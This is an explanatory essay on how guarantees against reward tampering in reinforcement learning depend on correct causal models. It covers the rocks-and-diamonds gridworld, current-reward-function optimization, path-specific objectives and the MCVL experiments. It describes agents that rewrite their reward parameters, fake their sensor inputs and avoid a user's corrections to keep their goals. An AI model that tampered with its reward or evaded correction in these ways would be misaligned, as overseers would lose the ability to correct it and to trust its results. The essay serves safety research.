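# How guarantees against reward tampering depend on a correct causal model

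## What tampering is and what a causal diagram can rule out

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system called the agent takes actions in an environment and receives a reward, a number that scores the results. Training shifts the agent towards the behaviour that gets the most reward over time. The designer builds a reward process meant to give high numbers when the agent does a task well, such as driving a car to an address. This process consists of sensors, a program that turns their readings into a score, and often a person who corrects the program or rates the agent's behaviour. These are all physical parts of the world the agent acts on, so it may be able to get more reward by interfering with them than by doing the task.

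Tampering is inappropriate influence by an agent on the process that produces its reward or feedback. Proposed designs meant to remove the agent's incentive to tamper include current-reward-function optimization, in which the agent scores imagined futures with the reward function it has now; path-specific objectives, which count only the effects of an action that occur through chosen causal paths; and decoupled approval, in which the action a person rates is sampled independently of the action the agent carries out. The argument for each design depends on a causal model. If that model omits a real path from the agent's actions to its reward, or labels the wrong object as the reward, the proof is still mathematically valid but does not apply to the system.

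### Two ways to tamper

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) divides tampering by which part of the process the agent interferes with. Reward function tampering affects the implemented reward function, the physical or software object that computes the agent's reward. The intended reward function is the one that would score the task correctly, and it may exist only in the designer's head. One example, labelled "partially real" in the paper, comes from *Super Mario*. Some versions of the game contain a bug that lets a particular sequence of moves run arbitrary code on the console, and a capable agent could in principle use it to give itself a maximal score. Reward function tampering also includes interfering with the human corrections that train or update the reward function.

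An agent can also tamper with the reward function's inputs, feeding it false information without changing the function itself. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that discovers a GPS receiver bug that lets it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. The program that computes the reward still runs as written, but it uses the wrong position.

Both definitions depend on what the designer intended. The designer hopes that the implemented reward function will match the intended one as long as certain conditions hold, such as the agent not modifying the source code. Influence counts as reward function tampering when it makes one of those conditions fail. For inputs, the designer allows some variation in how sensor readings relate to the facts. A robot that turns its head changes what its camera shows but stays within the allowed range, while one that holds a photograph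 in front of the lens does not. Misspecification is a separate problem, in which the reward function rewards the wrong states and the agent simply goes to them. Everitt and colleagues leave that problem open, and preventing all tampering would not solve it.

### How to read a causal influence diagram

This literature formally represents problems with causal influence diagrams, which combine the causal graphs of statistics with older charts from decision analysis. Each node in a diagram stands for a variable, and the arrows between nodes never form a loop. Square decision nodes stand for the agent's choices, diamond-shaped utility nodes for the quantities whose sum the agent maximizes, and round chance nodes for everything else. An arrow into a chance or utility node means that one variable may directly influence the other. An arrow into a decision node, usually dotted, is called an information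 link and shows what the agent can observe when it chooses.

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision D affects attendance A, which affects the students' test score U. The decision also affects the score directly, perhaps because students can replay a recording. The diagram therefore has three arrows: D → A, A → U and D → U.

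The diagram shows only which variables can influence which. Calculating their values requires a structural causal model, which gives each variable a structural function that computes it from its parents (the nodes with arrows into it) and its own random term. A decision node has no such function until the agent adopts a policy, which then serves as the function. For example, using invented figures and no randomness, suppose that attendance (A) is 80 per cent in the lecture hall and 50 per cent online, and that the score is 30 + A/2, plus 10 points if the lecture is online. The hall yields 70 points and the online lecture 65, so the optimal choice is the hall.

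An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged. If something forces attendance down to 50 while the lecture stays in the hall, the score drops to 55. The decision does not change, because influence runs only forwards along arrows.

The definition of an incentive uses a slightly more complex hypothetical. Let A(d) be the attendance under an alternative decision d, and let U(A(d)) be the score when attendance takes that value but everything else follows the lecturer's actual decision. If d is "online", U(A(d)) is 55 in the example, because attendance falls as though the lecture were online but the students get no recording. Carey and colleagues say that an agent has a control incentive on a variable X if, under every optimal policy, there is some situation with positive probability and some alternative decision d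 for which the expected value of U(X(d)) differs from the expected value of U. Since 55 differs from 70, the lecturer has such an incentive on attendance. *Agent Incentives* (2021) calls this an instrumental control incentive, which is the name still used.

*Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, explains instrumental control incentives less formally by supposing that the agent has two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through X and one that affects it in all other ways. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if the copy that works through X makes a difference to utility.

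One can test for an instrumental control incentive without any numbers. A diagram with a single decision permits such an incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. Attendance meets this criterion because of the path D → A → U. Carey and colleagues also consider a larger diagram in which student illness affects attendance. There is no instrumental control incentive on illness, even though the lecturer would no doubt prefer healthy students, because no arrow leads from the lecturer's decision to their health.

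### Absence and presence

The part of the criterion that matters for safety has a short proof. If no directed path leads from D to X, a different decision cannot change X, so X(d) equals X and U(X(d)) equals U. If D does influence X but no directed path leads from X to U, X(d) may differ from X, but utility stays the same. The two expectations are therefore equal in both cases, whatever the structural functions are. The designer doesn't need to know any probabilities or estimate how capable the agent is, which is why Everitt, Hutter and colleagues can describe their designs as robust to arbitrary increases in capability.

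A path in the diagram does not guarantee an incentive, because an arrow means only that influence is possible. If the lecturer's score were a flat 65, plus 10 for an online lecture, attendance would no longer affect it. The arrow A → U could stay in the diagram, since a structural function may ignore one of its inputs, but the incentive would be gone. When a path exists, the criterion guarantees only that some choice of functions would produce an incentive. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), which shows that an agent's intentions share graphical criteria with its instrumental control incentives, describes how to construct such functions by making utility depend only on the variable in question and making that variable depend only on the decision. The real functions may look nothing like these. Everitt and colleagues therefore hold that a diagram can establish the absence of an instrumental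 goal but never its presence.

A path in the diagram is still a reason to worry. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) concede that graphical tests can overestimate incentives. But they also cite Meek (1995), who showed that variables an ordinary causal graph allows to be dependent are dependent under almost all probability distributions, and they think a similar result probably holds for incentives. If so, a path with no incentive is the exception, and a designer should want a specific explanation for it.

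A diagram's safety guarantees depend entirely on the arrows it leaves out. A diagram with every possible arrow would fit any world and rule out nothing. Each missing arrow is a factual claim that one thing has no direct influence on another, and the proof of absence relies only on those claims. Adding an arrow that doesn't exist in reality causes a false alarm at worst, but leaving out a real one may produce a correct proof about a safer system than the one being built. This is the danger of an omitted path, a causal route from the agent's action to its reward that exists in the world but not in the diagram. Designers can't avoid the risk by declining to make causal assumptions. Carey and colleagues cite an argument by Miller and others that nobody can infer incentives without them.

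The theorem has limits even when every arrow in the diagram is correct. It concerns only what an agent has reason to influence, and an agent can still damage other variables as a side effect. It also covers only one decision by one agent. For problems with several decisions, Everitt and colleagues suggest either holding the other decisions fixed or treating the whole policy as a single decision, and they say both shortcuts have drawbacks.

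Their example of what can go wrong is actor-critic training, a common method in which one component, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, scores them. The actor's utility is the critic's score. In the diagram, no path runs from the action through the state of the environment to that score, so by the single-agent criterion the actor has no instrumental control incentive on the state. In practice the actor behaves as if it had one, because the critic learns to predict the reward that the state produces. The criterion fails to predict this behavior because it considers a single decision and treats the rest of the system as fixed, while the critic adapts.

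### The world, the diagram and the learned model

The designer's diagram can disagree with the world. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives a standard for comparing the two. In general, a diagram should contain a directed path from X to Y if and only if an outside intervention that changed X could affect Y. This is a claim about the physical system that one could, in principle, check by experiment.

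Many agents also have a learned world model, which can be wrong too. It is a predictive model of the environment acquired in training, and the designer does not label its internal variables. A causal influence diagram does not represent this model separately. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues note that a diagram represents an agent that "knows" the set-up it faces, either because its designers built the algorithm for that set-up or because earlier training prepared it. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues list the same limitation of their method, noting that incentives often depend as much on what an agent believes as on how things are.

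The *Super Mario* bug shows how the designer's diagram, the world and the agent's model can differ. A designer would naturally draw one route from the controller to the score, through the play of the game, but the world contains another, through the console's memory. If the agent's model also lacks the memory route, the agent will play the game, and testers will see exactly the behaviour they expected from the diagram. They will have learned little, since the good behaviour comes from the agent's ignorance and may end when the agent learns more. If the agent's model does contain the route, the agent can plan to use it. The agent's model might also contain a route that the world lacks, which may look harmless because the agent spends its effort on tampering that cannot work. An agent with no explicit model might still find the right moves by trial and error. Everitt and colleagues do not assume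 that tampering requires advanced causal reasoning, arguing that competence often comes before comprehension.

Guarantees against tampering come in three strengths, which are easy to confuse. "No path, therefore no incentive" is a theorem about the diagram, so no fact about the world can refute it. "This agent could gain nothing by tampering" is a claim about the world, and it follows from the theorem only if the diagram omits no real path. "This agent will not plan to tamper" is a claim about the agent's internal workings. It also requires that the agent's model agrees with the diagram on the relevant points and that the agent actually optimizes the objective in the diagram.

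The designs also differ in what they are most vulnerable to. Current-reward-function optimization and path-specific objectives both use a model to predict the consequences of actions and then score a selected part of those consequences, so an error in the model can make them fail even when the designer's diagram is right. Decoupled approval changes how feedback is gathered, and its guarantee depends more directly on how ratings physically reach the agent.

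### Rocks and diamonds

The standard small example is a gridworld (a board of square tiles) that Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and Krakovna call "rocks and diamonds". The agent moves between tiles and pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. In the basic version, the reward at each time step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there.

To make tampering possible, they put the reward function on the board. Two numbers, Θ_diamond and Θ_rock, now determine the reward:

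reward = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

Each number has its own tile and flips between −1 and +1 when the agent stands on that tile. Another tile represents a user who corrects the reward function. When the agent visits the user tile, Θ_diamond is set to +1 and Θ_rock to −1, the intended values. At the start, the reward function wrongly rewards rocks instead of diamonds. The designer assumes that the agent will not bypass the user tile and will keep off the two parameter tiles.

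A standard agent, one that maximizes the total reward it will receive, does better by violating both assumptions. Suppose a board has one diamond and two rocks. If the agent visits the user and then delivers the diamond, it receives 1 per time step from then on. If it walks around the user and delivers the two rocks, it receives 2. If it walks around the user, steps once on the diamond tile so that both parameters are +1, and delivers everything, it receives 3. This last plan is optimal if there are enough time steps to make up for the detour. Everitt and colleagues describe the same result, in which the agent sets both parameters to 1 and collects both rocks and diamonds. The intended reward function would give −1 to a goal area that holds one diamond and two rocks.

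In the diagram, A₁ is the agent's action at the first time step, and S₂, Θ₂ and R₂ are the object positions, reward parameters and reward at the next. The designer wants the agent to earn its reward by moving objects, along the path A₁ → S₂ → R₂. But the action can also change the parameters, so the diagram also contains A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂. Because Θ₂ lies on a directed path from decision to utility, the criterion permits an instrumental control incentive on it, but does not show that one exists. Everitt and colleagues claim only that a standard agent "may" have the goal of tampering, and they mention an exception, a reward function that already assigns the maximum to every state. The path remains in that case, but the agent has nothing to gain by tampering. The arithmetic for the board above, 3 against 2 or 1, shows that the incentive is real there.

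Another version of the game covers tampering with inputs. The agent and its reward function receive a view of only a few tiles near the agent, and the reward depends on the diamonds that appear in the current view of the goal area. Special tiles add fake diamonds or fake rocks to the view, like pictures taped to a camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by covering the view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area. The causal path runs from the action to the parameters of the observation, then to the observation, and then to the reward.

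Nothing in the physics of either board makes certain tiles a reward function. One could combine the parameter tiles, rocks and diamonds into a single state and draw only A₁ → S₂ → R₂. By the standard of Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, that diagram would be an accurate but coarser picture of the same process than one that gives the parameter tiles their own node. In the coarser picture, an agent that flips the diamond tile is simply playing well. Everitt and colleagues conclude that reward function tampering cannot be identified in a standard Markov decision process, the usual formalism of states, actions and rewards. Someone must first designate part of the environment as the reward function and state which kinds of influence on it are improper.

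## Current-reward-function optimization and the arrows it assumes away

Once a designer has marked part of the environment as the reward function, an agent using current-reward-function optimization scores its plans with the current reward parameters. The agent gains nothing directly by raising future parameters, because they do not enter that calculation.

Let m be the last time step. At time k, each kind of agent chooses the action that maximizes the expected value of a sum:

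standard agent: Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ), for t from k + 1 to m

current-reward-function agent: Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ), for t from k + 1 to m

The two lines differ in one subscript. Θₖ already has its value when the agent picks its action at time k, so no directed path can lead from the action to Θₖ. The tampering path A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂ disappears because the reward that counts at the next step is now R(S₂; Θ₁). The agent needs a model that predicts states and a way to evaluate its reward function on states that have not happened. Everitt and colleagues note in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* that this is easiest when the agent knows its reward parameters.

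Everitt and colleagues think Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter the problem, while designing Gödel machines. These are theoretical agents that can rewrite any part of their own code, including the reward function, once they have proved the rewrite useful. Schmidhuber required the proof to use the current reward function. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) similarly shows that an agent that modifies itself only when it expects a strict gain in value will not change its utility function.

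*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves that every optimal policy of a suitably designed agent is essentially non-modifying. This is stronger than Hibbard's result that some optimal policy leaves the utility function alone, which allows other optimal policies to rewrite it. The paper gives the example of a chess program that submits its moves as text and finds that the interface also accepts a command setting its utility to a constant 1. If the program evaluates the future with whatever utility function it will have then, the command is its best option. If it uses its current function and thinks ahead, it predicts that the command would leave it with no reason to play good chess, and so with fewer wins. The paper concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences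 of modifying itself and uses its current utility function to evaluate them.

### Two ways to treat a change of goal

A current-reward-function agent may have a different objective at each time step. If someone corrects its reward function halfway through the day, it may spend the morning pushing rocks into the goal area and the afternoon pushing them out again. Everitt and colleagues call this time-inconsistent behaviour and distinguish agents that take it into account when planning (TI-considering) from agents that ignore it (TI-ignoring).

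A TI-considering agent predicts that its later actions will serve its later reward function. It can therefore influence those actions by influencing its later reward parameters, along the path A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R(S₃; Θ₁). The best use of this path is to preserve the current reward function, because a later self with the same function will choose exactly the actions the present self would choose. The agent has no reason to prevent changes that leave the best policy the same, such as doubling the reward parameters for both rocks and diamonds.

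Suppose the board has one diamond and two rocks, and the reward function starts out wrong, giving +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. If we count only the final position, a TI-considering agent expects 2 from walking around the user and delivering the rocks. If it visits the user, its later selves will deliver the diamond and leave the rocks, which its current function scores at −1. If it flips the diamond parameter to +1, its later selves will deliver everything, which its current function scores at 2 − 1 = 1. A standard agent would choose this last plan and receive 3. The TI-considering agent delivers only the rocks, leaving the parameters alone but also avoiding the user, who would have corrected them.

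A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it will control all its future actions and will never observe its later reward functions. It expects a reward of 2 whatever happens to the parameters, and a detour would only reduce that, so it takes the shortest route. On Everitt and colleagues' board, that route crosses the user tile, so the agent receives the correction, replans with the corrected reward function and gathers the diamond, as intended.

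The good outcome depends partly on the layout. The design makes the agent indifferent, so it visits the user only if the user is on its way. If the user stood one tile to the side, the agent would walk past and gather rocks, and it would also step on a parameter tile if one lay on the shortest route.

Opinions of this indifference have shifted. Everitt, Filan and colleagues treated ignoring self-modification as a mistake designers were likely to make, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) still lists their "ignorant" agent as a self-modification risk "via indifference". By 2021, Everitt and colleagues presented the same property as a deliberate choice, since an agent that does not care about its future reward function will not resist having it corrected. In their view, the better design depends on whether it matters more that the agent protects its reward function from accidents or that it lets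 the user change it. A designer may also get either design without choosing it. Earlier analyses suggest that Q-learning, which estimates the value of acting optimally from now on, may be naturally TI-ignoring, while some variants of SARSA, which estimates the value of the behaviour the agent actually follows, may be naturally TI-considering.

### Three missing arrows

So far the reward parameters have had no job except to set rewards. Everitt and colleagues spell this out as three assumptions, each of which removes arrows from the diagram:

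- The reward function is private. No arrow runs from any Θₜ to a state, so the parameters cannot directly affect the world.
- The reward function is uninformative about state transitions. No arrow runs from the intended reward function, Θ*, to a state, so the parameters carry no extra news about what will happen next.
- The reward function is state-based. No arrow runs from Θₜ to a reward that the agent computes with other parameters Θₖ, so the score of a future state does not depend on which reward function is in place at that time.

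Under all three assumptions, the only instrumental goal a TI-considering agent may have for its reward function is to preserve it. The first and third assumptions alone ensure that a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function at all. The second is unnecessary in that case because the agent's plans never involve a later self reading the parameters. If a TI-considering agent is also uncertain about how the world works, the result further requires that the reward parameters and the unknown facts about the world neither influence each other nor share a common cause.

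The 2016 paper grouped these conditions under the name "modification independence" and called the part about the agent's beliefs "mainly a technical assumption". Drawing the diagrams seems to have changed the authors' minds. In 2021 Everitt and colleagues wrote that the assumptions "would be easy to miss without careful causal modeling", that they point to real failure modes, and that in many contexts they may not fully hold. They recommend judging case by case how badly an assumption fails and what follows. The way to do this is to restore each arrow that the assumptions removed from the diagram.

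Suppose first that the reward function is not state-based. The restored arrow gives the path A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂, even though the agent still computes R₂ with Θ₁. A crude example is a current reward function that rewards a higher number on a scoreboard. The scoreboard shows the output of whatever reward function is running at the time, so the agent is back to optimizing the standard objective and will tamper.

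Adding a penalty for self-modification is also a mistake. Everitt, Filan and colleagues considered this and found it unnecessary. Some modifications are useful, and it may be hard to write a utility function that permits only those. A penalty can also make the agent avoid correction, because penalizing any change in the parameters adds an arrow from Θ₂ to the reward. In rocks and diamonds, the user's correction changes the parameters, so a TI-ignoring agent that would have walked across the user tile now has a reason to go around it.

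The second assumption fails when the user's wishes affect the world as well as the reward function. For example, a user may want either diamonds or rocks, and tonight will move whichever they don't want to a shed. The agent's current reward function rewards rocks, so the agent needs to know whether the rocks will be in the shed tomorrow. It can flip a parameter and see whether the user flips it back. Θ₃ reflects the user's response, which a later self can use to decide where to look, along the path A₁ → Θ₂ → Θ₃ → A₃ → S₄ → R(S₄; Θ₁). This helps only if the later self still values rocks enough to use the information. If it does, a TI-considering agent has a reason to tamper that is unrelated to preserving its goal. A TI-ignoring agent has no such reason, because it plans as if its later selves will never see Θ₃.

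I expect the privacy assumption to fail most often in practice, but the logic does not depend on that expectation.

Restoring an arrow from Θ₂ to S₃ gives the path A₁ → Θ₂ → S₃ → R(S₃; Θ₁). The agent's action can then change the later reward parameters, which affect the state that the current reward function scores. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that changes its reward function to convince others that it is inclined to cooperate. An ordinary safety audit can create the same arrow. If engineers give the agent wider permissions when they approve of its reward parameters, those parameters affect the world, and the agent can gain by making them look good.

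### A machine that reads the reward function

An invented example shows that ignoring goal change does not protect against tampering here. The board is the same, with one diamond, two rocks and a reward function that starts at +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds, and the user is away. A second machine reads the parameter tiles. If the diamond parameter is +1, the machine delivers three extra rocks to the goal area. Changing a parameter reduces the agent's reward by one.

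A TI-ignoring agent compares two plans, scoring both with its current function. If it leaves the tiles alone and delivers the two rocks, it expects 2. If it flips the diamond tile first, it expects 2 + 3 − 1 = 4, so it tampers. It flips the tile to produce rocks, not to change its goal, and the new parameter value plays no part in its scoring. The outcome differs slightly from the forecast because the agent's later selves have a function that also rewards diamonds, so they deliver the diamond too. The intended reward function would score the final board at 1 − 5 = −4, compared with −2 if the agent had never touched the tile.

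A TI-considering agent foresees the diamond, which is worth −1 under its current reward function. It still tampers, because it expects 5 − 1 − 1 = 3, which is more than 2. In general, if the machine's delivery is worth b and the change reduces reward by c, a TI-ignoring agent tampers whenever b is greater than c. A TI-considering agent also subtracts whatever it expects to lose because its later selves have different goals.

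That extra term can reverse the usual ranking of the two designs. Suppose the machine delivers its rocks only if the rock parameter is −1, and the agent can push rocks out of the goal area again. The TI-ignoring agent still forecasts 4 and flips the tile. The TI-considering agent predicts that its later selves, for whom rocks now count against the score, will clear the goal area. It would then only lose 1 by flipping the tile, so it leaves the tile alone. Ignoring goal change therefore removes a reason not to tamper as well as the incentive to block corrections.

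Everitt and colleagues present their designs as an alternative to isolating or encrypting the reward process, because they expect a sufficiently capable agent to get around most defences. Under the privacy assumption, the designer must still make sure that nothing in the world other than the agent responds to the reward function, but need not keep the agent away from it.

### The path through the sensors

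Holding Θₖ fixed blocks only the paths that run through later reward parameters, so one can also regard it as a path-specific objective. In the formulas above, the reward function receives the true state Sₜ, but a real reward function usually receives an observation Oₜ. Let V₂ be the relation between the facts and the sensor readings at the next step. If the agent scores predicted observations with its current reward function, the path A₁ → V₂ → O₂ → R(O₂; Θ₁) remains intact.

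In the restricted-view version of rocks and diamonds, an agent whose reward function never changes predicts what it will see after covering its view with fake diamonds, and counts more diamonds there than the single real one could supply. Everitt, Filan and colleagues knew of this gap and left the problem of agents that subvert their own evidence to a companion paper.

Sharing a camera between the agent and its reward function can weaken the incentive, because covering the lens also blinds the agent, which may need to see to get its reward. Separate sensors remove this deterrent. A designer can also weaken the incentive by making reward depend on the whole history of actions and observations. Everitt and colleagues show that if some deterministic policy reliably does the task, then a history-based reward function exists that avoids the problem, because it can give reward only while the agent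 follows that policy. In their gridworld, it would reward an agent that steps up, steps right and stops. They concede that this is perhaps impractical, since a designer who could write such a function could usually program the policy directly. Their other proposal, scoring the agent's beliefs about the state instead of its observations, requires the designer to interpret those beliefs.

### Learning the intended function instead

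Everitt and colleagues also describe two designs that let an agent plan for corrections without resisting them. Both have the agent optimize a reward function it cannot influence.

The first is direct learning. The agent maximizes the intended reward function Θ*, which it cannot observe, and treats what the user says and does as evidence about it. The agent cannot tamper with Θ* because no arrow leads from its actions to Θ*. It can still affect the evidence, so direct learning needs its own version of the three assumptions: the user's data must not directly affect states, must be informative only about Θ*, and must not enter the reward. Under these assumptions, the only instrumental goal the agent may have for the data is to make it more informative. In rocks and diamonds, an agent that knows the user is trustworthy goes straight to the user tile.

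This design depends on a likelihood function, which gives the probability of each piece of user data for each possible Θ*. The designer has to specify this function, because the agent never observes Θ* or the true rewards and so cannot learn it from experience. Suppose the agent begins with even odds between "diamonds" and "rocks", and the designer specifies the function on the assumption that any correction is right nine times in ten. A bug or one of the agent's own actions then produces a false correction in favour of rocks, and the agent raises its probability for rocks from 50 to 90 per cent. If the likelihood function had included the path from the agent's actions to the data, the agent would have treated the correction as uninformative and left the odds even.

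The usual proposal is to assume that users pursue the intended task more or less rationally, but tampered data need not fit that pattern. The opposite mistake is just as serious, because an agent whose likelihood function treats genuine corrections as noise will disregard them.

A programmer trying to build a direct learner could easily build a TI-ignoring agent by mistake. Everitt and colleagues point out that this happens if the agent computes a best guess at Θ* from the data so far and scores every imagined future with it. A direct learner has to work out, for each imagined future, what it would have learned along the way.

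The second design uses a counterfactual reward function. The agent estimates which reward function the user would have installed if the agent had followed some fixed, harmless policy, and maximizes that function in the actual world. If the harmless policy is to go to the user and stay there, an agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that the user would have installed a function that rewards diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. Its actual behavior can't change what the user would have done under the harmless policy. Under the original three assumptions, which still apply, the agent's only possible instrumental goal for the real reward function is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one.

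The designer no longer has to write a likelihood function by hand, but the agent must be able to learn how the user makes corrections, and that mechanism must be the same in the actual and counterfactual worlds. Suppose the user corrects carefully when rested but approves almost anything when tired, and a busy agent tires the user out. If the agent's model has no variable for tiredness, the agent will learn from its busy days that the user rarely objects. It will then predict that the user would rarely object on quiet days under the harmless policy, when the user would in fact have objected. The agent's actions have thus influenced the supposedly untouched reward function through a path the model omits, from the actions to the user's tiredness to the corrections the agent learned from.

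Even with a correct model, the agent may ignore a correction that the user would not have made under the harmless policy. For example, a user might discover that the rocks are toxic only because the agent has started moving them. Everitt and colleagues consider the guarantees for both learning designs somewhat weaker than the one for TI-ignoring agents, because the learning agents still have an incentive to gather information, which they could do by forcefully interrogating the user. They suggest a combination in which the agent learns the reward function but ignores possible changes to the learning process, so that the user can switch the learning off if it causes trouble.

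### Imperfect agents

All these results concern agents that optimize perfectly. In response to the 2016 theorem, *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines agents that optimize imperfectly. These agents discount the future by a factor γ per step and can gain at most 1 per step, so their total discounted value is at most 1/(1 − γ). If each choice can fall short of the best one by up to ε, the value lost after t steps of possible self-modification can reach the smaller of ε/γᵗ⁻¹ and 1/(1 − γ).

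With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the potential loss starts at 0.01, grows tenfold about every 22 steps and reaches the maximum of 10 by step 67. It grows because discounting makes damage far in the future look small today, so an agent with a small tolerance for error may accept a modification that does great harm later. This is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every such agent will deteriorate this way.

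Tětek and colleagues found no such growth for agents that optimize perfectly but have slightly wrong beliefs about the environment. With the same numbers, that loss stays within about 1.65 out of 10, however long the agent runs. This can reassure designers worried about faulty causal models only if the errors are small. At ε = 0.5 the same formula gives more than 16, which exceeds everything the agent could earn and therefore guarantees nothing. They also still assume modification independence. Their agents' modifications have no direct effect on the environment, so their analysis doesn't cover a machine that reads reward parameters.

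### An implementation

For years the idea existed mainly as theory. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, built a version for standard learning algorithms and tested it on seven tasks. Their program, MCVL, checks new experiences before learning from them. When an observed reward differs from what its learned reward model predicts, MCVL trains two copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without, and simulates how each would behave. It scores both with its current reward model and value estimates, and keeps the experience only if the copy trained on it scores at least as high.

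In one task, a variant of rocks and diamonds, a switch changes the observed reward for rocks from −1 to +10, while diamonds remain better for true performance. The unprotected learner exploited the switch. On this task and the other six, MCVL performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward.

Opryshko and colleagues also ran a simpler test that is closer to the original idea. They froze the reward model after its initial training, removed the check and let the agent keep learning. This agent matched the comparison agent on five of the seven tasks, including rocks and diamonds, so a frozen reward function was often enough protection in those games. The approach failed where the frozen model was wrong. In a game where a supervisor is present only half the time, true performance collapsed, and nine of ten runs scored below the comparison agent's worst run.

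The sensor path also appeared in a tomato-watering game, where stepping into a bucket makes every tile look like a watered tomato. MCVL avoided the bucket only when the researchers gave it a transition model that tracked the true state of the garden. The current reward function alone could not distinguish real watered tomatoes from apparent ones, as one would expect from the diagram.

MCVL also depends on a reward model that starts out roughly right. The proof assumes that the program's estimates are within ε of the true return, and guarantees that the program will then reject any experience that would lower the true return by more than 2ε. In the gridworlds, the researchers got such estimates by first training the agent in copies of the games with the exploit removed, which they could do because they knew where the exploit was. They varied the amount of this training in one box-moving game,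 and MCVL did no better than the unprotected learner when it had none. For three simulated robots, random movement supplied enough clean data because it rarely triggered the exploits. Nothing in the environment responds to the agent's reward model in any of the seven tasks, so the experiments do not test the privacy assumption.

MCVL is TI-considering under the earlier classification, because it predicts how learning would change its behaviour and evaluates the result using its current values. It should therefore share that design's weakness. Opryshko and colleagues warn that a badly calibrated starting model can entrench bad preferences. If a user corrected the reward late in training, the correction would produce rewards that differ from the program's predictions, and the program would discard it if learning from it lowered the score under its current values.

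## Path-specific objectives when a path or a variable is left out

Current-reward-function optimization protects the reward parameters by scoring every imagined future as though they keep their present values. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extends the idea to any other part of the environment that an agent should not use as a means to an end. Its main example is a content recommender rewarded for each click. The recommender can get clicks by showing people what they like, or by changing their tastes until they are easier to predict. A penalty for bad changes is hard to define, because few designers would want to specify which tastes people ought to have. The method instead removes the recommender's reason to change tastes in any direction.

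### Delicate variables and stability

The designer first splits the environment's state into two parts. The robust part, S, holds the variables that the agent may use freely, and the delicate part, Z, holds the ones it should not use as tools. A variable is delicate if it is both subtle and manipulable.

A variable is subtle if it is hard to specify a reward for it, and Farquhar and colleagues list five ways this can happen. There may be no defensible ranking of the variable's values, as with political views. The designers may have a ranking in mind but be unable to describe it. They may be able to describe it but not enforce it. An implemented reward function has this problem because an agent that rewrites the function can also delete the penalty for rewriting it. The law may forbid the reward, as it might for a trading program that moves a market price on purpose. Or the variable may be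 used for something else, as when another agent relies on it as a performance score.

A manipulable variable is one that deliberate action can easily harm. It might also be easy to harm by accident, so the method requires the variable to be stable as well, meaning that side effects of the agent's other actions are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a variable that is both manipulable and stable to a puzzle box, which opens at once if someone presses the right spots but stays shut if they fumble with it or even use it as a mallet. They also borrow the distinction between accidents and attacks from computer security. A program that makes users type "Delete my_repo" before it deletes their work protects them from their own accidents but not from an attacker, who can type the same words.

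The causal argument deals only with deliberate influence. The assumption that the reward function is stable has to rule out any other influence, and no arrow in the diagram represents that assumption. On the rocks and diamonds board, for example, an agent with no incentive to influence its reward parameters will still flip one if the tile that flips it lies on the agent's shortest route, so the reward function is not stable on that layout.

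### Scoring an action in an edited world

Let a be an action the agent is considering, ā a default action, and π the policy the agent expects to follow afterwards. Z(a) stands for the values that the delicate variables would take over time if the agent chose a, and Z(ā) for the values they would take under the default. The two scores are:

standard score of a: U(a, Z(a))

path-specific score of a: U(a, Z(ā))

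To compute the path-specific score of an action a, the agent simulates the consequences of a with the same random events as in the default world, but uses the default world's value for every delicate variable. Judea Pearl's definition of a path-specific effect, which the method is based on, also subtracts the utility of the default action. That amount is the same for every candidate action, so it does not change which one scores highest.

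The central proposition in the 2022 paper is that this objective gives the agent no instrumental control incentive on Z. Using Z(ā) amounts to deleting every arrow into the delicate variables from the agent's actions or the robust state, from the present step onwards. The arrows from the robust state must be deleted because the agent could otherwise influence Z through S. No directed path then leads from the action to Z, so the graphical criterion rules out the incentive. The criterion applies to the edited diagram because an agent that is optimal for the path-specific objective in the real environment is also optimal for ordinary return in the edited one.

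The arrows out of Z remain, which fixes a weakness of current-reward-function optimization. That design needs a private reward function, because otherwise the agent may flip a parameter tile so that a machine that reads the tile delivers extra rocks. If the parameters are delicate and the default holds them fixed, the simulated machine reads the old value and delivers nothing. Flipping the tile then only lowers the agent's reward, so the agent leaves it alone.

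The designer still has to choose the default and estimate Z(ā). Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to do it:

- A policy baseline simulates how the delicate variables would develop if the agent followed some trusted policy. They consider this the most principled choice, but it requires a good simulation of the whole system.
- A state baseline uses a rule for how the delicate variables usually change from one step to the next, without reference to any policy.
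- A fixed state keeps the delicate variables at their current values, which is reasonable if they would have changed little anyway.

Whichever option the designer picks, the imputed value must not depend, even indirectly, on the action being evaluated. If it follows the environment's real response to the agent, the objective becomes the standard one again, and the agent regains the incentive to tamper with its reward.

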